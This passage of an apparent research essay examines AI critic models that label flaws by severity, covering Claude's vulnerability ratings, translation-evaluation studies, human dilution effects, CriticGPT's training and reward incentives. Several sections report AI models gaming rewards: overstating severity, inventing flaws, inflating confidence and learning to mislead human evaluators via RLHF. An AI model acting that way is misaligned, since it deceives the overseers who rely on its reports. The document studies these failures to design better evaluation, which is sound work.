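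Claude's rating was higher than the firm's in 169 cases and lower in 56. Claude overrated mainly by calling findings "critical". The firms kept only 170 of its 302 "critical" ratings (56%), compared with 96% of its "high" ratings. Weighted kappa is 0.77, the same as for the biased critic in the example. However, Claude gave a critical rating to 170 of the 189 findings that the firms considered critical, so a rater who started with Claude's critical findings would have seen 90% of the worst ones.

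Earlier, in May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 checked findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 were real, and reviewers confirmed 1,094 of the real ones as high or critical. That is 69%, compared with 96% in the November table.

The two sets of figures probably differ because they cover different findings. The November table includes only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists those it has reported or plans to report to the software's maintainers. Anthropic gives priority to high and critical findings, so one that a firm downgrades is less likely to make the list. By May, reviewers had already given lower ratings to 493 real findings that Claude had rated high or critical, but the November table contains only 57 such findings. Unless the firms later raised hundreds of ratings, most of the downgraded findings are missing,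 and the 88.0% overstates how well Claude's ratings would match the reviewers' across everything it found. Companies can avoid this problem by drawing the audit sample before experts rate anything and keeping every flag in it.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that Claude assigned its rating before any outside review, but not whether the firms could see that rating. Seeing it might have pulled their own ratings towards Claude's. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity criticized the ledger for leaving out the CVSS answers behind each rating. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether Claude misjudged the flaws or used a different standard from the firms.

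### Context the critic lacks

Anthropic attributes the firms' lower ratings to the severity rules that many software projects set for themselves. The firms take these rules into account, but Claude doesn't have them when it rates a finding. One project may give a low rating to a flaw that another would consider critical. When Anthropic and a project's maintainers disagree about severity, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainers.

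The same flaw can have different consequences for different users. The path-test flaw from earlier is critical on a server that holds customers' files, but minor in a program that only its author runs on a laptop. A wrong medicine dose may not matter in a short story, but could kill someone if a nurse relies on it. The code or the chatbot's answer may not show which situation applies. CVSS handles this with an optional second score that adjusts the basic one to a user's environment. The software company Red Hat keeps its own four-level severity rating separate from the CVSS score.

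A company can briefly tell its critic who will use the work and for what. If the company doesn't know, it can set a standard assumption, such as an adult who follows the answer without checking it. The critic also needs the option to leave a question open. When Feng and colleagues allowed this, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 both left open how an attacker would reach the flaw in three reports about software libraries. This was sensible because the answer depends on the programs that use the library.

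When severity depends on a fact the critic doesn't have, a conditional label can be more useful to the rater than a guess. From "critical if strangers can call this function, otherwise minor", the rater can see which fact to look up. Critics might add conditions to every flag, so the audit should also count how many conditional labels experts could have resolved using only the material the critic had.

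Experts can help separate missing context from poor judgment by labeling each flaw twice, first using only the information the critic had, then adding what they know about the users and the purpose. If the critic's labels match the experts' first labels but not their second, the company should give the critic more context. If the critic's labels are already higher than the experts' first labels, more context alone may not correct the bias.

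## How raters combine minor and critical flaws into one judgment

Even when every severity label is correct, a rater has to turn several flaws into one grade. A chatbot's answer might contain a dangerous medicine dose and four misspelt words, and the labels don't determine how much the misspellings should lower the grade. A company can use a fixed formula or leave the decision to the rater. Researchers who evaluate machine translation have tried both.

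### Fixed weights in translation evaluation

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a method in which trained experts mark every error in a translation, classify it by type and label it minor or major. A common rule then converts the marks into a score:

score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors).

A translation with one major error and two minor ones scores −7. The experts never choose the score themselves.

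Under this rule, if a passage with two major errors scores −10, a text that repeats the passage and its translation scores −20, although the quality is the same. One mistake can also be counted more than once. A translator of "I've entered the burrata dimension" chose the German verb for entering data, which made the auxiliary verb wrong too, so one confusion counted as two errors. Similarly, the four near-identical critiques of one omission in OpenAI's 2022 experiment would have counted it four times.

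*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, ESA, in which annotators choose the score themselves. They first mark each error as minor or major, without classifying its type. A minor error is one of style, grammar or word choice, while a major one seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to use. They then choose a score from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect) with their marks still on the screen. The researchers tested the method on 207 English passages, each with 13 German translations.

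Every annotator both marked errors and gave a score, so Kocmi and colleagues could calculate which error weights best fit the scores. With a weight of 1 for a minor error, the best weight for a major error was 4.8, close to the 5 in the formula. The number of major errors correlated with the score at −0.52, compared with −0.20 for minor errors.

The annotators may have learned part of this ratio from their tutorial. Its instructions were to give 80% to a sentence with one minor error and 20% to a sentence with one major error, so a major error lowered the score four times as much as a minor one. Annotators had to complete every tutorial item correctly before they could start. If the tutorial did shape their scores, a company could use worked examples to teach its own raters how much each severity level should count.

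The annotators' own scores also agreed better with an independent set of expert MQM ratings than scores calculated from their error marks did. The correlations were 0.227 versus 0.170 in one group and 0.250 versus 0.236 in another. One possible reason is that annotators can lower a score for a problem they can't mark. For example, the tutorial asked for a score of about 70% for a translation that sounded unnatural but had no clear error, while the formula would have treated that translation as perfect.

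### Adding and averaging

The MQM formula adds up the flaws. A rater who forms an overall impression may do something closer to averaging them. Suppose a minor flaw is worth 1, a moderate one 2, a major one 4 and a critical one 8:

| Flaws in the answer | Total | Average | Worst flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critical | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One critical and four minor | 12 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Nine minor | 9 | 1 | 1 |

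Adding four minor flaws to one critical flaw raises the total severity from 8 to 12 but lowers the average from 8 to 2.4. A rater who averages the scores would therefore give the answer a better grade for having more flaws. This is a mistake, because a misspelt word doesn't make a dangerous dose less dangerous.

A rater who adds up severity scores would prefer the answer with one critical flaw to the answer with nine minor flaws, because the minor flaws have a higher total. In RLHF, this preference would make dangerous answers more likely. Larger gaps between the severity levels would help. If a critical flaw had a weight of 100, no realistic number of typos could outweigh it. Judging an answer only by its worst flaw also solves this problem, but ignores every other difference between answers.

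A critic that lists many nitpicks makes good answers look bad if raters add up the severity of the flaws, and makes the worst answers look better if they average it.

### Which rule people follow

In *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) tested how people combine a drug's side effects into one judgment. US drug advertisements have to list both severe and frequent side effects, and many of the frequent ones are minor. In one experiment, 804 people listened to a real advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard all 78 seconds, and the others heard a version without the three seconds that mention nausea, dry mouth and constipation.

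People who heard the full advertisement, which listed both major and minor side effects, rated the side effects as less severe than people who heard only the major ones (5.43 out of 7, compared with 5.62). They also remembered more of the major side effects, so they had not stopped listening. Four experiments with printed texts produced the same result. Psychologists call this effect *dilution*, and across the studies it lowered severity ratings by an average of 0.285 standard deviations, a small amount.

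The ambiguity of the question "How serious are the side effects?" doesn't fully explain the result. A participant could reasonably answer it for a typical side effect, but people in the print experiments also rated the overall risk of using the drug as lower when the list included the minor side effects. In the one experiment that asked how safe the drug was, they rated it as safer, even though an additional side effect can't make a drug safer.

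But people did not give every side effect equal weight. In the last experiment, everyone saw memory loss, depression, severe liver problems and suicidal thoughts, and some people also saw headache and dry mouth. With the weights of 8 and 1 from the example above, adding the two minor side effects would reduce the average by 29%, but the actual ratings fell by about 6%, from 5.85 to 5.52.

People who put a list together don't seem to expect dilution. In seven studies reported in *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012), presenters failed to anticipate that their audience would average the items. People judged a $750 fine for littering more severe than the same fine plus two hours of community service. A designer who has a critic list every small flaw to strengthen the case against a bad answer could be making the presenters' mistake.

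Whether people add or average may depend on how far apart the items are in strength. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) ran four experiments on arguments for a proposal. When a politician gave one strong argument for renovating a cultural center, adding three weaker ones increased support from 3.88 to 4.22 out of 5. For a railway project, adding three weak arguments reduced support from 3.75 to 3.47. Participants had rated the strong and weak arguments 0.78 points apart for the center and 1.31 points apart for the railway. In a later experiment that varied the strength directly, moderate arguments helped a strong one, while weak arguments hurt it.

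The evidence for the drop in the railway experiment is fairly weak, since a two-sided t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about .08. If the pattern holds for flaws, listing a major flaw beside a critical one would make an answer look worse than listing the critical flaw alone, while adding a typo would make it look better.

Arguments against something may work differently. In *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide*, Nordmo and Selart (2015) gave students two, three or four strong claims that a fish-farming company harmed the environment. The number of claims did not significantly affect how much the students liked the company. Each extra claim should have lowered the rating if students added the claims together, but should have changed it little if they averaged them or followed the worst-flaw rule.

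Nordmo and Selart then replaced one of three strong claims with a weak one and found no dilution. This is weak evidence against averaging because each group had only about 30 to 40 students. Replacing a strong claim is also a different test from including an extra weak one. Whether people add or average the strengths of the claims, the replacement should weaken the case, so the result fits neither model.

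The order of the flaws could matter too. In *Alternation between different types of evidence attenuates judgments of severity*, Whitman, Zhao and Todd (2017) had students watch twelve years of damage to an orchard, half from insects and half from mold, and then rate the crops. Ratings followed the actual amount of damage less closely when the two types alternated than when each type came in one block, though alternation did not make the damage look milder overall. A critic that groups similar flags might therefore help raters slightly.

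Almost all of this evidence comes from students or members of the public who gave a quick impression of something unfamiliar. Trained raters, by contrast, have definitions of the severity levels and grade similar work every day. The ESA annotators did give major errors far more weight than minor ones, but this doesn't rule out dilution. Annotators in the main test marked an average of 0.45 errors per passage, so probably few passages had both a major error and several minor ones. The correlations would then mostly reflect the difference between passages with and without an error. Researchers could test for dilution by showing trained raters the same major error with and without minor ones beside it.

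### When an AI marks the errors first

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested a version of ESA that closely resembles a critic with severity labels. An AI system based on GPT-4 marked possible errors in each translation and labeled them minor or major. Professional translators could remove, move or add marks and change their severity. They then chose a score from 0 to 100 without seeing any score from the AI. The study used the same passages as the original ESA test.

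The table compares their results with those of the AI alone and of four groups that worked without it. The researchers used the first ESA group as their comparison:

| Who marked the errors | Errors per passage | Share labeled major | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA annotators, first group | 0.45 | 37% | 81.8 |
| ESA annotators, second group | 1.00 | 32% | 84.5 |
| MQM raters hired by Kocmi and colleagues | 0.53 | 33% | None chosen |
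| MQM experts in an earlier evaluation | 3.37 | 33% | None chosen |
| AI alone | 1.51 | 45% | None used |
| ESA annotators with the AI's marks | 1.63 | 46% | 76.7 |

With the AI's help, annotators marked more than three times as many errors as the first group and gave scores 5.1 points lower. They also worked slightly faster, at 52 seconds per passage instead of 58.

The extra errors could easily be real. Without any help, the second ESA group found twice as many errors as the first, and the MQM experts found more than the AI-assisted annotators did. The number of errors people mark depends a lot on who they are and how thoroughly they look.

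The severity labels are more questionable. All four unaided groups labeled between 32% and 37% of errors as major, although they found very different numbers of errors. The AI labeled 45% as major, and the annotators who started from its marks labeled 46%. Language models have overrated severity in several other comparisons with human experts, so the AI's share may have been too high.

The lower scores are harder to explain. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the AI's marks drew attention to a translation's negative aspects. But the groups contained different people, and some people are stricter than others. The second unaided group marked more errors than the first but gave higher scores.

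The annotators didn't just add up the flaws they marked. Under the MQM formula, the average penalty would have roughly quadrupled, from 1.1 points in the first unaided group to 4.6 with the AI's help. The points that annotators themselves deducted from 100 rose by only 28%, from 18.2 to 23.3.

### Did the annotators rely too much on the AI?

Zouhar and colleagues concluded that *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an AI's suggestions uncritically, was low. One of their reasons was that annotators made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning. This suggests the annotators didn't become more careless over time, but they could have relied on the AI too much from the start.

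The researchers therefore also included translations in which they had replaced a few words with nonsense, such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." The AI's marks did not cover the nonsense. Annotators with AI help marked it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for annotators without it. Those with AI help were evidently still reading the text, not just the parts the AI had marked.

Annotators noticed the nonsense more often with the AI, but they penalized it less consistently. They also saw the original version of each damaged translation, so they should have scored the damaged one lower. They did so in 86% of cases without the AI and 76% with it. The average score fell from 79.5 for the originals to 52.6 for the damaged versions without the AI, and from 75.8 to 52.6 with it.

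Both groups gave the same score, 52.6, although the AI-assisted group had marked an average of 4.48 errors per damaged translation and the unaided group only 1.86. If annotators simply added up errors, the AI-assisted group should have given lower scores. The worst flaw may largely determine the grade, or the smaller errors flagged by the AI may have diluted the effect of the nonsense. The groups may also have differed in strictness, so we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right.

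Annotators also accepted fewer of the AI's marks after one of these tests, going from 84% in the document just before it to 73% in the document just after. Zouhar and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to the AI's errors, which seems right. But the AI's marks in the next document were presumably no worse than usual, so the drop also shows the spreading distrust found in the betting game described earlier.

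The severity edits are the weakest evidence for the claim. Annotators changed the severity in 12% of cases, and 60% of these changes were increases. If the 12% refers to all of the AI's marks, annotators raised about 7% of the labels and lowered about 5%. If they had applied the same standard as the unaided groups, they should have lowered more labels than they raised, unless the AI's errors were more serious than the ones people usually find.

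The interface may have contributed. The instructions explained that clicking a mark would raise its severity or remove it, but not how to lower the severity, so an annotator who thought a "major" label was exaggerated might have left it alone to save time.

With the AI's help, the correlation between different annotators' scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533. Zouhar and colleagues also argue that automation bias can't explain the consistency of the final scores, because only the annotators assigned them. But the annotators could see the AI's marks when they chose a score, and the researchers describe the marks' influence on the scores as the biggest advantage of their method. People who start from the same marks will tend to agree more, whether or not the marks are correct.

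Better evidence that the help was useful comes from the scores for individual passages, where the AI-assisted scores correlated more closely with the independent expert ratings than the unaided scores did. The AI's marks therefore seem to have improved the scores on balance, even if they also biased the severity labels.

The bias could still matter when the scores are used to compare AI systems. The AI that marked errors was based on GPT-4, and both it and the annotators it assisted ranked GPT-4 as the best translation system. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and suggest using more than one model to mark errors. A company that uses a critic to grade answers from a closely related model would face the same risk.

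The experiment shows that annotators did not accept the AI's marks blindly, but the marks may still have influenced their judgment considerably.

### Revising errors that someone else has marked

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether professional translators produce better MQM annotations when they start from a list of existing errors. The translators revised error marks on Chinese-to-English and English-to-German news translations, without knowing whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or from one of two AI systems.

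They treated the three sources very differently:

| Source of the marks | Kept unchanged | Changed | Deleted | New errors added per 100 existing ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41 |
| A colleague | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59 |
| An AI system | 48% | 23–28% | 25–29% | 174–202 |

The translators changed or deleted about half of the AI's marks and added many of their own. When working from scratch, they had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems, so an AI list that looked long to the ESA annotators would have looked short to them. One of these AI systems was also used in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, so the same critic can overwhelm one group of raters while missing most of the errors another group would find.

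To judge quality, Riley and colleagues needed a reference, since there is no perfect list of translation errors. They used marks that human translators had made and then revised, because revision had improved agreement between separate groups of people. They then measured how often two sets of ratings agreed on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another:

| Reference | Language pair | Agreement without AI | Agreement with AI |
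|---|---|---|---|
| Translator who revised their own marks | Chinese–English | 52.8% | 53.0% |
| Translator who revised their own marks | English–German | 59.8% | 63.2% |
| Translator who revised a colleague's marks | Chinese–English | 53.0% | 55.2% |
| Translator who revised a colleague's marks | English–German | 57.9% | 63.0% |

Starting from the AI's marks improved agreement with the reference marks in all four comparisons, though one gain was tiny. This is stronger evidence than the higher agreement among Zouhar and colleagues' annotators, because the reference marks did not start from an AI's list. Revising the AI's marks also took less time than starting from scratch, by 12% for Chinese–English and 2% for English–German.

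The researchers also tested for over-reliance by planting false errors in one document for each language pair. They randomly selected one or two words that no human had marked and labeled them as a major error. Translators deleted most of these marks, but kept 12.8% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. Under the MQM formula, each false error in English–German added an average penalty of at least 1.2 points to a translation, more than a genuine minor error would add.

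A few translators accounted for much of the planted errors' acceptance. The median translator kept 8.8% of the planted errors in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, but one English–German translator kept 78.8%. An average can therefore hide a rater who accepts most planted errors. The planted errors appeared among a human translator's genuine marks, so the test measures trust in an existing list more than trust in an AI.

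### Separating the number of flaws from their labels

A severity label could change a grade by giving the rater new information about a flaw, or by leading the rater to treat the flaw as more serious than it is. Measuring either effect requires showing raters the same flaws with different labels, and neither translation experiment did this. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, the AI supplied the errors and the labels together. In Riley and colleagues' experiment, every planted error had the label "major", so we can't tell whether translators would have deleted more of them if the label had been "minor".

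The MQM formula gives a rough estimate of how much each change could have contributed. Without the AI, the first ESA group's average penalty was 1.1 points. With the number of errors up to 1.63 but the share of major errors still at 37%, the penalty would have been 4.0. The higher share of major errors raises it to 4.6. About five-sixths of the increase comes from the number of errors and one-sixth from their severity. This split applies only to the formula's penalty, and the annotators' own scores didn't follow the formula.

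In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, labelers gave lower ratings when they saw a model's critiques, even though the critiques had no severity labels. At least some of the drop in the ESA scores could also have come from raters seeing more flaws, regardless of how the flaws were labeled.

Sivanathan and Kakkar's last experiment includes the closest test of a label on its own. A third group saw the full list of six side effects, with the four major ones in large, bold red type. They rated the side effects at 5.84 out of 7, compared with 5.52 for people who saw the same list in ordinary type. People who saw only the major side effects gave practically the same rating (5.85), so the emphasis removed the dilution even though the minor side effects were still listed.

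Red type differs somewhat from a severity label, and people already know that suicidal thoughts are worse than a dry mouth. A rater may not know whether a flaw in unfamiliar code is serious, so a label could have a larger effect on that judgment, especially if the label is wrong. Still, the result supports displaying critical flaws prominently and keeping minor ones visually separate, which would work only if the critic used its top label sparingly.

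## Training critics without rewarding exaggeration

Training can teach a critic to overuse its top severity label. If people rate a critic's flags and training makes highly rated flags more common, any wording that raises ratings will become more common too, whether or not it is accurate. This can happen without any intent to mislead. Training can inflate confidence scores in the same way, since a flag marked 95% may get a better rating than the same flag marked 60%.

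### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT is a well-documented example of a critic that learned from human approval. It dates from 2024 and builds on GPT-4, so its results reveal little about current models, but its training shows where exaggeration could pay. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the main steps:

1. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.
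2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own descriptions. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including its overall quality.
3. OpenAI trained a *reward model*, a second AI model that predicts these overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

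The critic's reward depended on how contractors rated its critiques. OpenAI told them to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks. On the rating form, contractors recorded whether a critique caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, but not whether it overstated a real problem. A critic could lose points for a trivial remark, so it might have earned a better rating by presenting the same remark as a security risk.

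*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* acknowledges in its appendix that the model occasionally overstates the severity of issues. In the earlier path-test example, CriticGPT also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, with a warning that this could create "unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions". Read-only access is the safer choice, so at least the warning about vulnerabilities looks exaggerated. McAleese and colleagues didn't measure how often the model overstated severity or whether training made it do so more often.

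The inserted bugs also restrained the critic because a contractor who has just planted a bug can easily tell whether a critique found it, so a persuasive critique of something else is less likely to win. Contractors agreed with each other much more about whether a critique caught a known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse in automated tests, which the researchers suspect was due to inconsistent ratings.

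However, this restraint applies only to the known bug, so a critic could find that bug and still exaggerate everything else. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average than the ones ChatGPT made by itself, and most of the training code contained one. A critic trained on such code might become biased toward reporting severe flaws in ordinary work.

### The trade-off between catching bugs and inventing them

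Longer critiques were more likely to catch a given bug and more likely to contain nitpicks or invented problems. Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT more cautious. Its claims were more often correct, but on naturally occurring bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's.

OpenAI then used a search to make the critiques longer. For each piece of code, the system produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

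reward model's score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

Suppose one critique has a score of 1.5 and comments on three passages, while another has a score of 0.9 and comments on five. With a length modifier of 0.2, the shorter critique ranks higher, at 2.1 to 1.9. With a modifier of 0.5, the longer one ranks higher, at 3.4 to 3.0. By changing the modifier, a company can choose how many spurious flags to accept in return for more real ones without retraining the critic.

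With this search, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases on naturally occurring bugs, partly because they contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems. The researchers still considered the rate of both quite high, and they didn't know which balance between catching bugs and avoiding false flags would be best for RLHF. The length modifier controls how many flags the critic raises, but not how serious each one sounds.

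Another result shows why contractors' approval of critiques is hard to interpret. CriticGPT reviewed a large set of ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, OpenAI asked contractors to review the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Many of the extra problems were probably real, but persuasive critiques would also have raised the percentage, and nobody independently checked whether the problems were real.

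### When an inflated label pays

A simple model shows how much checking it takes to make exaggeration unprofitable. Consider a flaw that is really minor. If the critic labels it minor, the flag earns an average approval of *a*. If the critic labels it critical, the flag earns *b* when nobody checks the label and −*k* when an expert catches the exaggeration. If experts check a share *v* of all flags, the inflated label earns (1 − *v*)*b* − *vk* on average. This is more than *a* when

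*v* < (*b* − *a*) / (*b* + *k*).

With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.4, the limit is 0.3 / 1.2, or 25%. A company that checked only 10% of flags would reward exaggeration, because the inflated label would earn 0.68 and the honest one 0.5.

The gap between *a* and *b* exists because raters give more credit for flags that seem serious. This is reasonable, since finding a critical flaw is worth more than finding a minor one. But a rater who doesn't check the flag credits the label rather than the flaw.

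With a larger penalty, the company can check fewer flags. To make exaggeration unprofitable while checking only 5% of flags, it would have to raise *k* from 0.4 to at least 5.2. But large penalties are risky when experts disagree about severity. Suppose experts who check a truly critical flaw mistakenly call the label exaggerated 15% of the time. With a penalty of 5.2 and 40% of flags checked, the honest label earns only 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.15 × 6 = 0.44 on average. Calling the flaw minor earns 0.5, so the critic would learn to understate critical flaws. When the company checks 40% of flags, a small penalty is enough to deter exaggeration.

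Economists have studied a similar problem with human advisers. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a well-informed sender whose interests differ from those of the person who acts on the message. They showed that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls into.

In a standard version of their model, applied to severity labels, a flaw's true severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the critic does best when the rater believes it is 0.1 higher than it is (a bias of 0.1). Two labels can carry information if "minor" covers flaws below 0.3, which average 0.15, and "major" covers the rest, which average 0.65. For a flaw at the boundary, the critic does best if the rater believes 0.4, which is equally far from both averages, so switching labels gains nothing. Three labels can't all carry information, because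 the critic would always gain by moving some flaws up a level. If the bias is only 0.05, three labels can work. If it is 0.25 or more, no labels can carry information.

Adding more severity levels may therefore draw no extra information from a biased critic. The model assumes that the rater knows about the bias and allows for it. Raters who never learn which flags were real often can't do this, so exaggerated labels may be misleading as well as vague.

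The critic's bias can range from none to complete opposition to the evaluator's interests. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that full honesty is possible when the two sides want the same thing, but messages carry no useful information when their interests are directly opposed. This model assumes that lying is free, which is why penalties help. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from free lying to a setting where the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Checks with penalties move a critic towards the latter setting, where it may still gain by leaving flaws out.

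### Why the Brier score rewards honest confidence

Confidence scores are probabilities, so a company can reward them with the Brier score, the squared difference between a score and the outcome. If a flag has a probability *p* of being real and the critic states *q*, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

If a flag has probability *p* of being real and the critic states a confidence of *q*, the expected squared-error loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on *q*, so the expected loss is lowest when *q* equals *p*. For a flag with a 60% chance of being real, the expected loss is 0.24 if the critic states 60% and 0.33 if it states 90%.

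A result in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes this more intuitive. In a hypothetical group of raters with every possible threshold *t*, each rater accepts a flag only if its score is at least *t*. A rater gains 1 − *t* by accepting a real flag and loses *t* by accepting a spurious one. The raters' total gain is exactly half of a common training reward based on the Brier score. If the critic states 90% for a flag with a 60% chance of being real, raters with thresholds between 60% and 90% accept it and lose on average. If it states 30%, raters with thresholds between 30% and 60% reject it, though accepting it would have benefited them on average.

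All this depends on the outcome being adjudicated validity. Suppose the company instead counts a flag as correct when a rater approves it, and the rater can see the score. If the chance of approval is 0.3 + 0.6*q*, the expected loss is

(0.3 + 0.6*q*)(1 − *q*)² + (0.7 − 0.6*q*)*q*² = 0.3 − 0.2*q*².

| Stated confidence | Chance of approval | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.300 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
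| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.100 |

The loss keeps falling as the stated confidence rises, so the critic does best by always claiming 100% confidence, even in spurious flags. At 75%, the score matches the approval rate exactly, but claiming 100% gives a lower loss because raters approve more flags when the stated confidence is higher. A test that also used approval as the outcome would make the critic look fairly well calibrated, since raters would approve 90% of the flags marked 100%, though perhaps only half of those flags would be real.

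The distortion is smaller when the score has less influence on raters. If the chance of approval is 0.6 + 0.2*q*, where *q* is the stated score, the critic does best by stating 83%, although raters then approve only 77% of its flags. For weak flags with a chance of 0.2 + 0.2*q*, it does best by stating 17%, although raters then approve 23%. In both cases, the score's influence on raters leads the critic to state a score further from 50% than the actual approval rate.

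### Evidence from models that answer questions

This argument assumes that higher stated confidence wins more approval. The most direct evidence concerns reward models that judge answers rather than critiques. Leng, Huang and colleagues (*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, 2024) took two copies of the same answer and gave one a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the answer was bad. Models trained with RLHF or a related method also stated mostly high confidence, while earlier versions of the same models used more of the scale.

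People may not share this preference. Reward models learn from human choices, but the answers in their training data rarely include explicit confidence scores, so the bias could come from how the models generalize.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgment. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests, because human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

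Training increased human approval by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points for answers and 14.3 points for programs, but correctness barely improved. Evaluators became more likely to accept wrong outputs, by about 24 points for answers and 18 for programs, and more confident when they did so. The question-answering model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read.

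A critic could learn similar tricks, such as inventing evidence for a flaw. But Wen and colleagues' models were defending their own output, not criticizing someone else's. Raters may spot tricks more easily in one case than in the other, so the effect could be larger or smaller with critics.

### Evidence from critics

Studies show that critics exploit poorly chosen rewards, though not always by exaggerating. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to list the flaws in a mathematical proof and give the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the reward depended only on how close this score was to an expert's. The critic could therefore get full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if it invented the flaws it listed.

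The researchers dealt with this by training another model on experts' ratings of such lists, then multiplying the critic's reward by that model's rating. The average quality rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. Because the same model supplied the reward and measured the improvement, some of the gain may come from the critic learning what that model rates highly.

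Models often give bad reasons for correct verdicts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers and explain why. When the choice was correct, 26% of explanations from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, were still flawed. Some raised only nitpicks and missed the main problem. The researchers judged each explanation by comparing it with a human's, so a valid point the human didn't make could count as a flaw.

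Rewards can also make a critic too harsh or too lenient. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), the training data contained unequal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and the critic quickly learned to call nearly every solution wrong. Training on equal numbers of each solved the problem. In *Critique-RL* (2025), the reward depended on whether another model improved its answer after reading the critique. The critic became too cautious and encouraged the other model to leave its answers alone.

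Some pressure to exaggerate remains even when the reward depends on the truth. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a critic for convincing an AI judge of the correct verdict on a solution. Progress was slow, and the paper does not establish why. Such a critic would earn more reward by overstating a real flaw whenever that helped the judge reject a wrong solution.

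None of these studies measured whether approval training raises a critic's severity labels or makes its stated confidence less honest. The evidence for those effects comes from question-answering models and from people.

### Bug reporters with a reason to exaggerate

People who report software vulnerabilities for a reward are in a similar position to critics. On the bug bounty platform HackerOne, reporters can choose a severity level themselves, and severity helps determine the range of payments, according to the help page *Severity*. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) cites earlier research in which reporters and software testers said a working demonstration is needed to convey a flaw's severity. A maintainer who receives only a severity label has little to check it against.

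Sidechannels' blog post *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* argues that the main problem at well-defended projects has shifted from invented bugs to real bugs with inflated severity and scope. This is one writer's opinion, but incentives could produce such a shift. HackerOne scores reporters on their ratio of valid to invalid reports, and projects can filter out reporters with low scores. This discourages invented bugs, but a real bug reported with exaggerated severity presumably still counts as valid. A company that checks only whether its critic's flags are real would also fail to discourage exaggeration.

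Not every disagreement is due to exaggeration. The US standards agency NIST compares submitted severity ratings with its own. In an example from NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026), HackerOne rated the loss of confidentiality as low, but NIST rated it as high because the submission listed nothing that would limit the loss. As the platform, HackerOne may not have the same reasons to exaggerate as a reporter who wants a bounty.

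Reputation can also bias human approval. *From Reviewers’ Lens* (2025) found that reporters with better reputations tended to get more favourable decisions in borderline cases. A critic's reputation might likewise affect how raters judge its doubtful flags.

### Hiding scores and labels while people rate flags

The simplest remedy is to remove the critic's scores and labels before people rate its flags. An inflated label can then no longer increase approval, so *b* equals *a* in the model and the critic gains nothing by exaggerating, even without checks. Almost nothing is lost, because raters can still see the scores later, when they use the flags to judge work.

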